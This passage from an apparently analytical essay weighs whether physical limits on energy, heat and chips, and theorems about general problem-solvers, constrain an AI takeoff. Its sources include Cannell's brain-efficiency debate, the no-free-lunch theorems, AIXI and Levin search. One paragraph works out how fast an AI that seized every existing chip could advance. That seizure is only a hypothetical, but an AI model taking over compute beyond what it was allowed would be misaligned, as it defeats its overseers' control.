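They estimate that physical limits would allow about 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year on Earth. Simulating one worker might take 10²³ FLOP a year, so this would support 10¹⁷ virtual workers, about ten million times the present population. Their figure doesn't depend on chips reaching Landauer's limit. They estimate that the Earth receives 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight, which would power about 6.5 × 10³⁹ 4-bit operations a year at the CMOS limit if chips used all of it.

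If each virtual worker instead needed as much energy as a person uses today, the workforce could grow by only 3 to 4 orders of magnitude. Land is a tighter constraint. About 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land is built up, so the built-up area could grow less than a hundredfold. But even if output could grow only a hundredfold, it could grow at 30% a year for almost 18 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that fundamental physical limits are "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They call bottlenecks in energy, land and equipment only "unlikely" to prevent it. Such bottlenecks can arise well before an economy reaches physical limits, for example when it has plenty of sunlight but too few power stations.

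### Why a distant ceiling doesn't guarantee a fast rise

This case is a strong argument against the claim that physics would stop an intelligence explosion near human level, but it provides much less evidence that an explosion would be fast. Physics allows a spacecraft to travel more than a thousand times faster than any has so far, but engineers can't work out from that limit how to build one or how long it would take. Hutter accepts that engineering difficulties could stop progress well below the physical limits, and Forethought adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow it.

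The height of the ceiling affects how long progress can keep accelerating. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research becomes less productive as software approaches its limit. AI could make ten years of progress in one year if the limit is more than 10 orders of magnitude away and research stays productive until software gets close to it. They think it is plausible but unlikely that both conditions hold.

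## The case that limits on energy and heat bind early

Much of the improvement that physics allows over today's chips may be unachievable in practice. Cannell, who wrote the essay on the brain as a universal learning machine, argues that the kinds of computer people know how to build are approaching their limits, and that evolution brought the brain close to those limits long ago. If he is right, most of the possible hardware improvement will already have happened by the time AI matches the brain, leaving little to drive a rapid takeoff.

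*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. Yudkowsky's main reason is that neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. On this estimate, better hardware could in principle recover nearly six orders of magnitude in efficiency.

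### Cannell's argument step by step

The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV) per erased bit, where one eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Cannell gives three reasons why a working brain or chip needs far more.

The first is reliability. Heat flips a bit protected by an energy barrier E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of 0.1 eV, about one switch in 50 fails. With 1 eV, one in 6 × 10¹⁶ fails, but a chip with ten billion transistors, half of them switching a billion times a second, would still make about 80 errors a second. Cannell assumes a reliable bit needs 1 eV, more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

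Synapses, the junctions between neurons, also use energy. A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection and represents the result as an amount of electric charge. Random variation in the number of charged particles limits the precision of the result to about ½ log₂ N bits for N particles. An 8-bit result therefore needs 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, particles. At 0.1 eV each, that is roughly 6,500 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

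Finally, moving signals takes energy. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses up to 1 eV to pass on a bit. The brain has perhaps a billion metres of wiring (10¹⁸ nanometres) carrying about 10 bits a second, which takes about 1 watt. Conventional chips use more energy because they keep connection strengths in memory, away from the circuits that use them, while the brain stores each connection strength in the synapse that uses it. Moving 10¹⁵ bits across 3 centimetres takes 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts.

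Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, which need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Wiring raises the minimum to 1 to 2 watts and accounts for at least half of it. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, so on these figures it is within a factor of ten of the practical limit.

The least well-supported number in this argument is the precision of a synapse. Each additional bit of precision quadruples the energy required, so a 5-bit synapse, which is closer to what some measurements suggest, needs only about 100 eV. Cannell replies that synapses vary in precision and that the most precise ones dominate the average.

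### A physical limit or an engineering limit

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes every step. A computer can use a large amount of energy to hold a bit securely and then recover most of that energy, so reliability doesn't raise the minimum heat. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue either. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, so the minimum heat is under 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

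Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which turn all the energy of each bit into heat, and conceded that he should have said so more consistently. Optical connections avoid this loss but are too bulky for most of the wiring inside a chip, and he considers superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil replied that an argument about what engineers find impractical is less conclusive than one based on thermodynamics, because someone may invent a way around the practical obstacles.

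The two sides disagree less about the brain than about which minimum to compare it with. If the brain spends 10 watts on 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, each operation uses between 60,000 and 600,000 eV. That is about 200,000 to 2 million times DaemonicSigil's minimum, a range that includes Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. The same energy is only 10 to 100 times Cannell's minimum for a synapse.

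Ho and colleagues' estimate for ordinary chips supports Cannell's choice of a practical limit. Their central figure works out to about 1,300 eV per 4-bit operation, which is much closer to Cannell's 6,500 eV for 8 bits than to 0.32 eV.

Cannell's model of wires has fared worse. The physicist Steven Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry a bit down a wire. Chips waste energy in their wires because engineers use the higher voltage for both. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so it is about (500/0.7)², or 500,000, times what it needs to be. Tiny voltage converters beside each transistor, or mechanical switches that work at low voltage, could in principle remove most of this loss. Byrnes thinks these ideas are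 physically sound but isn't counting on anyone to mass-produce them.

A prize contest for checking Cannell's claims produced a direct counterexample. Ege Erdil, one of Ho's co-authors, suggested calculating the heat loss in a real cable, and another contestant did so for a thick coaxial cable. The cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's claimed minimum of 10. Cannell replied that larger wires can be more efficient and that he had meant a trade-off between energy and size. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, says he became much more sceptical of the tile model but still finds many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

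Physicists outside this debate also doubt that the brain is near the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, reports finding that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, come within about a factor of 100 of the limit. He expects neurons to do much worse, because they use such complicated machinery to send one bit along a fibre, but says he doesn't know. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel gives the example of biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Even if they are right, the brain could still be near the limit for practical machines.

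### How much computation the brain does

Calculating the brain's efficiency requires knowing how much useful computation it performs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated this in four ways. One estimate, based on the brain's mechanisms, gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Another takes the computation used by AI systems that recognise images and scales it up from the small share of the brain that might do similar work to the whole brain, giving roughly the same range. A third uses the brain's energy budget and the Landauer limit to set a ceiling of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software.

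The table shows how Cannell's conclusion changes across this range, assuming the brain uses 10 watts. The last column compares the brain's efficiency with that of Nvidia's Rubin chip, which performs about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

| Useful computation (FLOP per second) | Energy per operation (joules) | Multiple of Cannell's minimum for a synapse | Brain compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
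| 10¹³ | 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | 18 times less efficient |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10 | 6 times more efficient |
| 10¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.1 | 560 times more efficient |

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Cannell is roughly right. At 10¹³, existing chips are more energy-efficient than the brain, and better designs could go much further. At 10¹⁷, the brain would use less energy per operation than Cannell's minimum, so either its operations are less precise than he assumes or the minimum is wrong. Carlsmith also estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance, which may be less than the brain does. If a computer could match a person with 10¹³ FLOP per second, most of the brain's 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second would be unnecessary, however efficiently it performed each one.

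Comparing the total energy used by brains and AI systems doesn't settle the matter either. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) notes that brains learn over a lifetime with orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. At 20 watts, a common estimate for the whole brain, 30 years of learning takes about 5 megawatt-hours. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, training GPT-6 Astra would have taken about 26 gigawatt-hours, or 5,000 times as much. But this gap combines differences in hardware, software and the amount learned, so it can't show how far any one of them is from its limit.

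A better test would hold the task constant. Cannell thinks the retina is close to optimal at its fairly simple job of filtering images. Engineers could build a chip of the same size that does the same filtering as accurately and quickly, then measure the energy it uses per image. If the chip needed a thousandth of the retina's energy, Cannell's claim would fail for that circuit. For the brain as a whole, the most useful measurement would be the least computation any AI system needs to match people on a broad set of tasks. Each system that matched people with less computation would lower the upper end of Carlsmith's range.

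### Running more chips

Energy efficiency limits a takeoff only if energy is scarce or expensive. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* considers an AI server that performs as well as a brain but uses 1,000 times as much power. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $2 an hour, which is less than the wage of almost any skilled worker. Airlines likewise buy jets because they are fast and carry passengers, even though birds may fly further on the same energy.

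Cannell accepts that energy isn't the main obstacle to the first human-level AI. He estimates that such a system would use about 1 kilowatt and cost up to $20,000 a year to run on rented chips, including about $2,000 for power and cooling. But he denies that extra chips would make one mind think much faster. He estimates that holding a brain-sized network in memory takes about 1,000 chips of 2021 design, which can then run about 1,000 copies at human speed. A million chips would run a million copies, each no faster than before. Chips that stored connection strengths beside the circuits using them could run a mind faster, but Cannell expects these to come later.

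A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objects that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell replies that manufacturing chips takes time. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he counts fewer than a million high-end AI chips in the world, with a combined output of about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and assumes that each further level takes ten times as much as the one before. If human level takes 10²⁶, an AI that seized every chip would need ten days to advance one level. If it takes 10²⁴, the first two levels would take about a day in total, and the third another ten days. Cannell says three levels might fit into a week, which is slightly too fast on his own numbers. His count also covers only the chips that existed at the time, and training GPT-6 Astra alone would have occupied all of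 them for more than nine days.

This reply shifts the argument from energy to the supply of chips, and the efficiency dispute matters much less for total capability than for capability per watt. One gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, would power a million of Cannell's 1-kilowatt agents, or 100 million if each used as little power as a brain. Cannell thinks the world could eventually power up to a trillion brain-scale agents and increase economic output at least a hundredfold, but he disputes that one system could achieve most of that growth in days.

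Better software is the other way to get around a hardware limit. Cannell doubts that software can suddenly improve by many orders of magnitude, because evolution and AI researchers independently arrived at neural networks. He also points to video games, where programmers soon exploit each new generation of hardware fully. Even a very clever programmer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on a 1970s Atari. Cannell calls this part of his case softer and less quantitative. Forethought's method, after the correction for GPT-6 Astra, still leaves room for about 10 orders of magnitude of software improvement, so a takeoff could be large even if Cannell is entirely right about hardware.

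### Waste heat as a planetary limit

Almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's ability to shed this heat will become the main constraint on AI within decades, ahead of data or capital. They regard solar and wind power as safe because these redirect energy the Earth already receives, while fossil and nuclear power add new heat. (Solar power is not quite neutral, since dark panels absorb sunlight that pale ground would have reflected.)

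Zhu and Zhu don't specify a growth rate or a ceiling, but a rough calculation can supply both:

1. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates about as much, as if its temperature were 255 kelvins.
2. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so one degree of warming increases it by about 4/255, or 1.6%.
3. Adding 1.6%, or 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts, of new heat would therefore warm the planet by about one degree. That is nearly 100 times humanity's present energy use of 2 × 10¹³ watts.
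4. If AI chips used 0.2% of the world's electricity in 2025, they drew about 7 × 10⁹ watts. They would need to use about 270,000 times as much to reach the total in step 3.

That is 18 doublings. If AI's power use doubled every year, it would reach the threshold in the early 2040s. At 20% growth a year, it would take nearly 70 years. Climate feedbacks such as extra water vapour could lower the threshold to perhaps a third of that level, but this would remove only one or two doublings. More efficient chips would delay reaching it, since a 200-fold improvement allows between seven and eight doublings of computation with no extra heat.

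Zhu and Zhu's warning about "the coming decades" is therefore plausible if very fast growth continues, but AI would first have to use far more energy than all of humanity does now. A shortage of power stations would probably slow AI's growth sooner. Zhu and Zhu worry that the climate could fail abruptly at a much lower level of energy use, but they don't estimate that level. They want AI development to continue and hope it will cut waste elsewhere in the economy, but recommend keeping total heat at or below its present level. Even under that rule, AI's power use could grow up to about 3,000-fold if it displaced all other power use.

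They also consider moving data centres into space, where the only way to lose heat is to radiate it. At 300 kelvins, a surface radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre, so each gigawatt needs about 2.2 square kilometres of radiating surface. This agrees with their statement that orbital data centres would need radiators of several square kilometres.

### Walsh and Yampolskiy on limits to intelligence

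Intelligence might also have a ceiling. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expects AI to surpass humans but doubts there will be runaway growth in its intelligence. He grants that physical limits on machines are probably much higher than those on brains. But complex systems can have other limits, such as Dunbar's number, which limits people to between 100 and 250 stable social relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think human intelligence is either close to such a limit or far below it.

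The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had made similar arguments in 2015. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, he agrees that limits exist but says they may be too distant to affect what people would experience as an intelligence explosion. He adds that physical constants might change over time, but this barely supports his case because he gives no reason to expect a change that would help computers.

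Neither of them estimates where the ceiling is, and Dunbar's number supports Walsh's argument less than it seems to. The number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, which suggests that bigger brains raise the limit on group size. AI developers can enlarge their systems far more easily than evolution can enlarge brains.

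## What the theorems about general problem-solvers prove

Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree about a ceiling on intelligence, and neither can say where it is. Mathematicians have proved more definite results about general problem-solvers. Some theorems seem to show that no general method is better than any other, which would favour specialists. Others describe a single program that does almost as well as the best specialist on a very wide range of problems. The theorems are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about which problems count and how much computation is available.

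### The no free lunch theorems

The physicist David Wolpert proved the no free lunch theorem for learning in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He compared algorithms by their errors on examples they had not seen, because a program can get the examples it has seen right just by storing them. He showed that for any two algorithms A and B, there are "as many" possible patterns on which A makes fewer of these errors as patterns on which B does.

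A small case is easy to prove:

1. As in LeCun's count, two bits allow four inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11) and therefore 16 yes-or-no functions.
2. A learner sees the answers for 00, 01 and 10 and has to predict the answer for 11.
3. Whatever three answers it sees, exactly two of the 16 functions fit them. One gives 0 for the last input and the other gives 1.
4. Any prediction is therefore right for one of the two functions and wrong for the other. The same is true for all eight possible sets of three answers, so every learner is right for 8 of the 16 functions.

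The proof holds however the learner makes its prediction. If it predicts the more common of the three answers, it is right for eight functions, including OR and the function that always gives 0. Predicting the less common answer instead makes it right for the other eight, including AND and XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one bit is 1).

Wolpert's most striking example concerns cross-validation, which means testing several methods on data held back from training and picking the best. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the worst, and over all possible patterns it succeeds just as often. This matters for the inclusion argument, in which a general reasoner chooses whether to do a task itself, build a specialist or borrow one. If it chooses by testing the options, it relies on an assumption about the world. Wolpert (2020) writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that nobody has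 formalised this assumption, although hardly any scientist doubts it.

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved a similar result for search. They considered algorithms that examine a finite table one entry at a time, looking for, say, the lowest number. Averaged over all possible tables, every such algorithm does equally well after examining the same number of different entries. An algorithm that tries to move towards lower numbers does no better on average than one that tries to move towards higher numbers or picks entries at random.

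This comparison excludes running time and computing resources, which Wolpert and Macready left to future work. The theorem therefore can't show how a general reasoner would compare with a specialist that had the same computer and the same amount of time.

### When the theorems apply

The results above count every function equally. Suppose instead that the two constant functions, "always 0" and "always 1", each have a probability of 1/4, and the other 14 functions share the remaining half. The learner that follows the majority is then right about 71% of the time, and the one that follows the minority about 29%. If AND and XOR each had a probability of 1/4 instead, the two percentages would swap.

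To get an algorithm's expected performance, Wolpert multiplies its performance on each problem by the probability of meeting that problem, then adds up the results over all problems. An algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. Wolpert treats equal probabilities as a mathematical tool and denies that the theorems support them as a description of the world. But averaging over all possible sets of probabilities produces another no free lunch theorem, so a designer choosing an algorithm has to know something about which structure real problems have, not only that they have some.

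Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for all search algorithms to perform equally on a set of equally likely functions. They do so if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that reshuffling which input gets which answer always produces a function in the set. For example, the four functions from two bits to one bit that output 1 for exactly one input form such a set. Finding that input takes 2.5 tries on average, whatever order an algorithm tries the inputs in. Such sets are rare. Of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions from two bits to one bit, only 31 are closed under permutation, or about one in 2,100. Igel and Toussaint argue that sets of practical problems are unlikely to be closed in this way. If someone shuffled the squares of a relief map, for instance, the result would almost never look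 like a landscape.

The theorems apply to specialists too, because any algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse than it on the rest. This is true whether the algorithm is good at predicting protein structures alone or at a thousand different fields. Goldfeder and colleagues can fairly cite the no free lunch theorems against the idea of a system that is best at everything computable, but the theorems give no reason to expect a specialist to beat a general reasoner at useful tasks. Anyone who believed that all problems carry equal weight in the real world would also have to give up on specialists, because a protein model's past successes would be no evidence about its next prediction.

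A general reasoner can offset its successes on some functions with a tiny drop in average accuracy on the rest. With 20 input bits there are about a million inputs and 2^1,048,576 functions, of which fewer than 2^1,001 have descriptions of 1,000 bits or less. Even if a learner were perfect on all of those, its average on the remaining functions would only have to fall below 50% by less than one part in 10^315,000. As in LeCun's count, almost all of the remaining functions are patternless tables.

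### Whether real problems share enough structure

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that one learner can suit many fields. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. At most one in 512 bit strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string.

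Goldblum and colleagues use this to explain why learning fails when all datasets are equally likely. Almost all such datasets are incompressible, and a model much smaller than an incompressible dataset cannot fit its labels appreciably better than chance. Real data are more compressible. When the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets, the labels shrank far too much to be random.

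They also tested whether a design made for one field would work in another. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained computer vision networks on these images. The networks performed well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A mathematical bound based only on the networks' preference for simple solutions accounted for most of this success.

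Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the formula became more complex. The bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, tended to produce simple patterns.

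These results explain why one kind of learner can work in many fields, but they don't show that it is the best in any of them. A vision network that does well on airline delays might still do worse than a method designed for tables, which can also prefer simple solutions and can use facts about tables. A simple pattern can also take a lot of computation to find or continue. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers do a limited amount of computation per input, so they cannot carry out many simple algorithms.

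Goldblum and colleagues also calculate how much data it takes to choose between models. With 20,000 test examples, someone could pick the best of 100 million models, and its measured accuracy would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy with over 99% probability. This supports the claim that a general reasoner can find out which specialist to use. But the calculation covers only data, not the cost of training the models, which would be $100 million at one dollar each.

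Wolpert had already answered an earlier attempt to use Kolmogorov complexity to refute the no-free-lunch theorems. In his view, such work assumes that short programs are more likely, and the theorems allow for that assumption. Goldblum and colleagues go further by measuring the simplicity of actual datasets, although nobody can prove that future data will be equally simple. This is the problem of induction, and it applies equally to specialised and general reasoners.

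Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) object that the no-free-lunch theorems treat learning algorithms as working from data alone. Many standard algorithms also need the user to supply a model of each problem, meaning a set of assumptions about it. One can justify such an algorithm relative to the model. This suggests that a general reasoner could use one method in many fields if it could find a good model for each. The theorems don't rule that out, but finding the models may take most of the effort.

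### Solomonoff prediction

If simple patterns are more likely, an ideal predictor should favour them. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how. In a simplified version, the method and its guarantee run as follows:

1. Consider every program that might be generating a sequence of 0s and 1s, and give a program of length l a weight of 2^−l. With a suitable coding, the total weight is at most 1.
2. Predict the next symbol according to which prediction has more weight behind it.
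3. After each error, discard the programs that were wrong. They held at least half the remaining weight.
4. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, its weight of 2^−1,000 never disappears. The total can therefore halve at most 1,000 times, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 errors, however long the sequence continues.

Solomonoff's method needs no specialist knowledge to predict weather, music or share prices, as long as some program generates the data. Legg (2006) writes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that sequence prediction could be considered solved if the method were computable. It isn't computable, because no program can always tell whether a given program will produce another symbol or run forever without doing so.

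### A formula for universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The sum covers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones.

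A high score doesn't require breadth. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that got full reward in the simplest environment and none in the others would score 0.125. A general agent that got 70% of the reward in every environment would score 0.110. One that got 80% would score 0.126, slightly more than the specialist.

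AIXI, an agent Hutter had proposed earlier, has the highest possible score. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) describes it as Solomonoff's method of prediction combined with the standard theory of rational choice. AIXI is also incomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that the formula for the score is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

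No agent can score more than AIXI, so intelligence on this measure has a ceiling. Hutter considers whether that rules out an intelligence explosion. In noughts and crosses, players soon reach perfect play and can't improve further. Perfect play also exists in chess, but programs can keep getting closer without reaching it. Even a difference of a thousandth on the scale might decide which of two advanced agents wins a conflict. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of the scale but can't rule it out, so the ceiling on Υ doesn't settle Walsh's question either.

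### How the ideal agent depends on its assumptions

The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to judge decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, as a reason for these weights.

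The choice of programming language does little harm to prediction in the long run. If a 500-bit program can translate one language into another, switching languages lengthens the shortest description of any sequence by at most about 500 bits. Solomonoff's predictor might then make 500 more errors, but not an unlimited number.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent that acts can be stuck with a bad initial belief, because it learns only about the actions it takes. Suppose AIXI starts out strongly believing that it will never get another reward if it does anything but turn left. While it keeps turning left, it sees exactly what it would otherwise expect, so it never gets evidence against this belief. If it gives the belief a probability of 99%, it expects any other action to be worth at most 0.01, so it keeps turning left as long as it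 expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

For any program, however foolish, the same trick yields a language in which AIXI behaves almost exactly like that program. Changing the language used for scoring can also bring AIXI's intelligence score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and the score of any computable agent arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of language.

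AIXI also satisfies a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter show that every agent meets this standard when the comparison covers all computable environments, so meeting it doesn't show that AIXI is any better than an agent that always takes the same action.

The languages in these proofs are contrived. A "natural" language might not cause such trouble, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. Extra exploration would also help, since an agent that sometimes tried turning right would discover that the threat was false. Leike and Hutter's results therefore show that even an agent with unlimited computation needs suitable starting assumptions, not that general agents must fail. Wolpert's formula similarly requires an algorithm to be aligned with its problems.

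### Searching through every possible specialist

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI need infinite computation, but other general methods can run on an ordinary computer. These methods come close to proving the inclusion argument because they find a specialist program for a problem and then use it.

In the 1970s Leonid Levin devised a search method for solving problems whose answers are easy to check. Factoring a large number is one example, because multiplying the factors checks the answer. Levin search runs every possible program side by side and gives a program of length l a 2^−l share of the running time. If some program of length l finds and checks the answer in t steps, Levin search takes at most about 2^l × t steps.

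The factor 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so theorists can treat it as a constant. But for a program of 1,000 bits (125 bytes, less than a short paragraph of text), it is 2^1,000, or about 10^301. Even if the program needed only one step to run, Lloyd's ultimate laptop would take about 2 × 10^250 seconds to finish the search, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

For a 40-bit program the factor is about 10¹², which existing computers can manage. A program that is long in one language may be short in another. If a library of useful routines let a programmer write the 1,000-bit program in 40 bits, the search would become practical. Knowledge can therefore shorten the search far more than faster hardware can, which helps explain why real general reasoners learn so much before they attempt new tasks.

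Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by such a large factor. The algorithm starts with a precise description of the problem and does three things at once:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit.
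- It spends another 10% working out what those time limits are for the input at hand.
- It spends 80% running the program with the lowest time limit found so far.

For any program p that provably solves the problem within time t(x) on input x, Hutter proves that

total time ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to compute t(x)) + c.

The numbers c and d depend on p but not on x. On large enough inputs, the algorithm is usually at most about five times slower than the best program with such a proof. Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one takes a number proportional to n^2.81. Given only the textbook method, Hutter's algorithm would come within a factor of five of the faster method's speed on large enough matrices, and would do the same for any even faster method with a suitable proof.

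The drawback is the size of c, the number of steps needed to find the proof. For a proof of L bits, c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², leaving out a further constant. If L is 1,000, that is about 10^309 steps, and few useful proofs are that short. The algorithm can remember its progress, so it does this search only once per problem, like the work B of building a specialist in the earlier example. But no user will ever have enough tasks for the savings to add up to 10^309 steps. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous", and suggests that better theorem-provers could reduce them.

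Hutter's guarantee also excludes programs that work but have no proof of correctness, and poorly specified tasks such as writing a persuasive letter. Excluding unproved programs keeps the guarantee consistent with a theorem by Manuel Blum, who showed that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones.

### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Levin's and Hutter's methods are short programs with enormous running times. Legg proved that a short program's predictive power is limited even if it has unlimited time and data.

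For any computable predictor, someone can write a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor is wrong every time. This program consists of a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence it produces is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits or more. Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits is enough.

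The limit applies to specialists and networks as well as to single general systems, because a network is also a program. It isn't very restrictive in practice. A one-gigabyte file holds 8 billion bits, so large AI models can be very complex.

Legg also found an important exception. A single short program can learn any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce, at least for large n, so only sequences that take extraordinarily long to generate require complex predictors. The short program works by running every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. Predicting the symbol after the first 100 would take about 6 × 10^60 steps. For patterns that real processes could produce, a short general predictor is therefore possible in principle but far too slow. A practical predictor can save time by storing knowledge, which makes it longer.

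Legg proved a further limit using an argument like Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Beyond a certain level of complexity, perhaps around 1,000 bits, there are programs that will learn all sequences up to that level, but no consistent system of mathematics can prove that any particular program is one of them. Legg expects work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental. An AI that designed its own successors would face the same limit, so it would have to use time and computation to test at least some of their general abilities.

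### Which reading each theorem settles

Mathematics rules out a general reasoner that wins at every task. For any given predictor, Legg's contrary program generates a sequence that defeats it, while a trivial program made for that one sequence gets every symbol right. But specialists and networks can't win at every task either.

Levin's and Hutter's theorems prove that a general program can find and use a specialist if the problem is precise enough and time is unlimited. The inclusion argument is therefore logically sound for such problems on the acquisition reading, but the overhead of these particular methods is too large to be practical.

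None of the theorems settles the equal-resources reading. A theorem that did would have to specify which tasks matter, how often each comes up, and how much computation, memory and data both systems have. It would also have to limit how much extra compute breadth requires. Let r(k) be the training compute needed to match specialists in k fields, divided by the compute needed for one specialist. In the earlier example of ten fields with 70% of their training in common, r(10) is 370/100, or 3.7. With a thousand such fields, it would be about 300. A general reasoner with the same training compute as a specialist would then perform as if it had only about a three-hundredth of that compute. If a theorem proved instead that r(k) never exceeds 2 for the tasks people care about, a general reasoner would need at most twice a specialist's training compute, however many of those fields it covered.

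Legg suggests that theories of prediction could similarly limit both the predictors and the processes they predict, and consider how quickly predictors learn. He expects this to be much harder to analyse. Choosing the mix of tasks is also difficult. Hernández-Orallo describes a compromise that treats all solutions of the same difficulty as equally likely, then combines the results across a range of difficulties. Wolpert and Macready warn that a plausible set of probabilities is often hard to work out even for a single family of problems, such as planning round trips. Nobody has done so for the full range of useful work, so r(k) remains something to measure by testing general and specialised systems on the same tasks.

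## How general and specialised models compare on the same tasks

Published test results give only a rough idea of r(k), because the systems they compare rarely had the same training compute or data. They do show that in late 2026 general models lead in competitive programming and mathematics, while specialists lead in predicting protein structures, forecasting hurricanes and playing chess. A specialist that is no better than a general model can still be worth using because it is cheaper. A general model that does badly alone may do well once it can call other programs.

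### Competitive programming

In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat all the human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), it won both divisions. In the algorithmic division, where programs must compute exact answers efficiently, it solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 humans solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* notes that this was an exhibition match at an event OpenAI sponsored.

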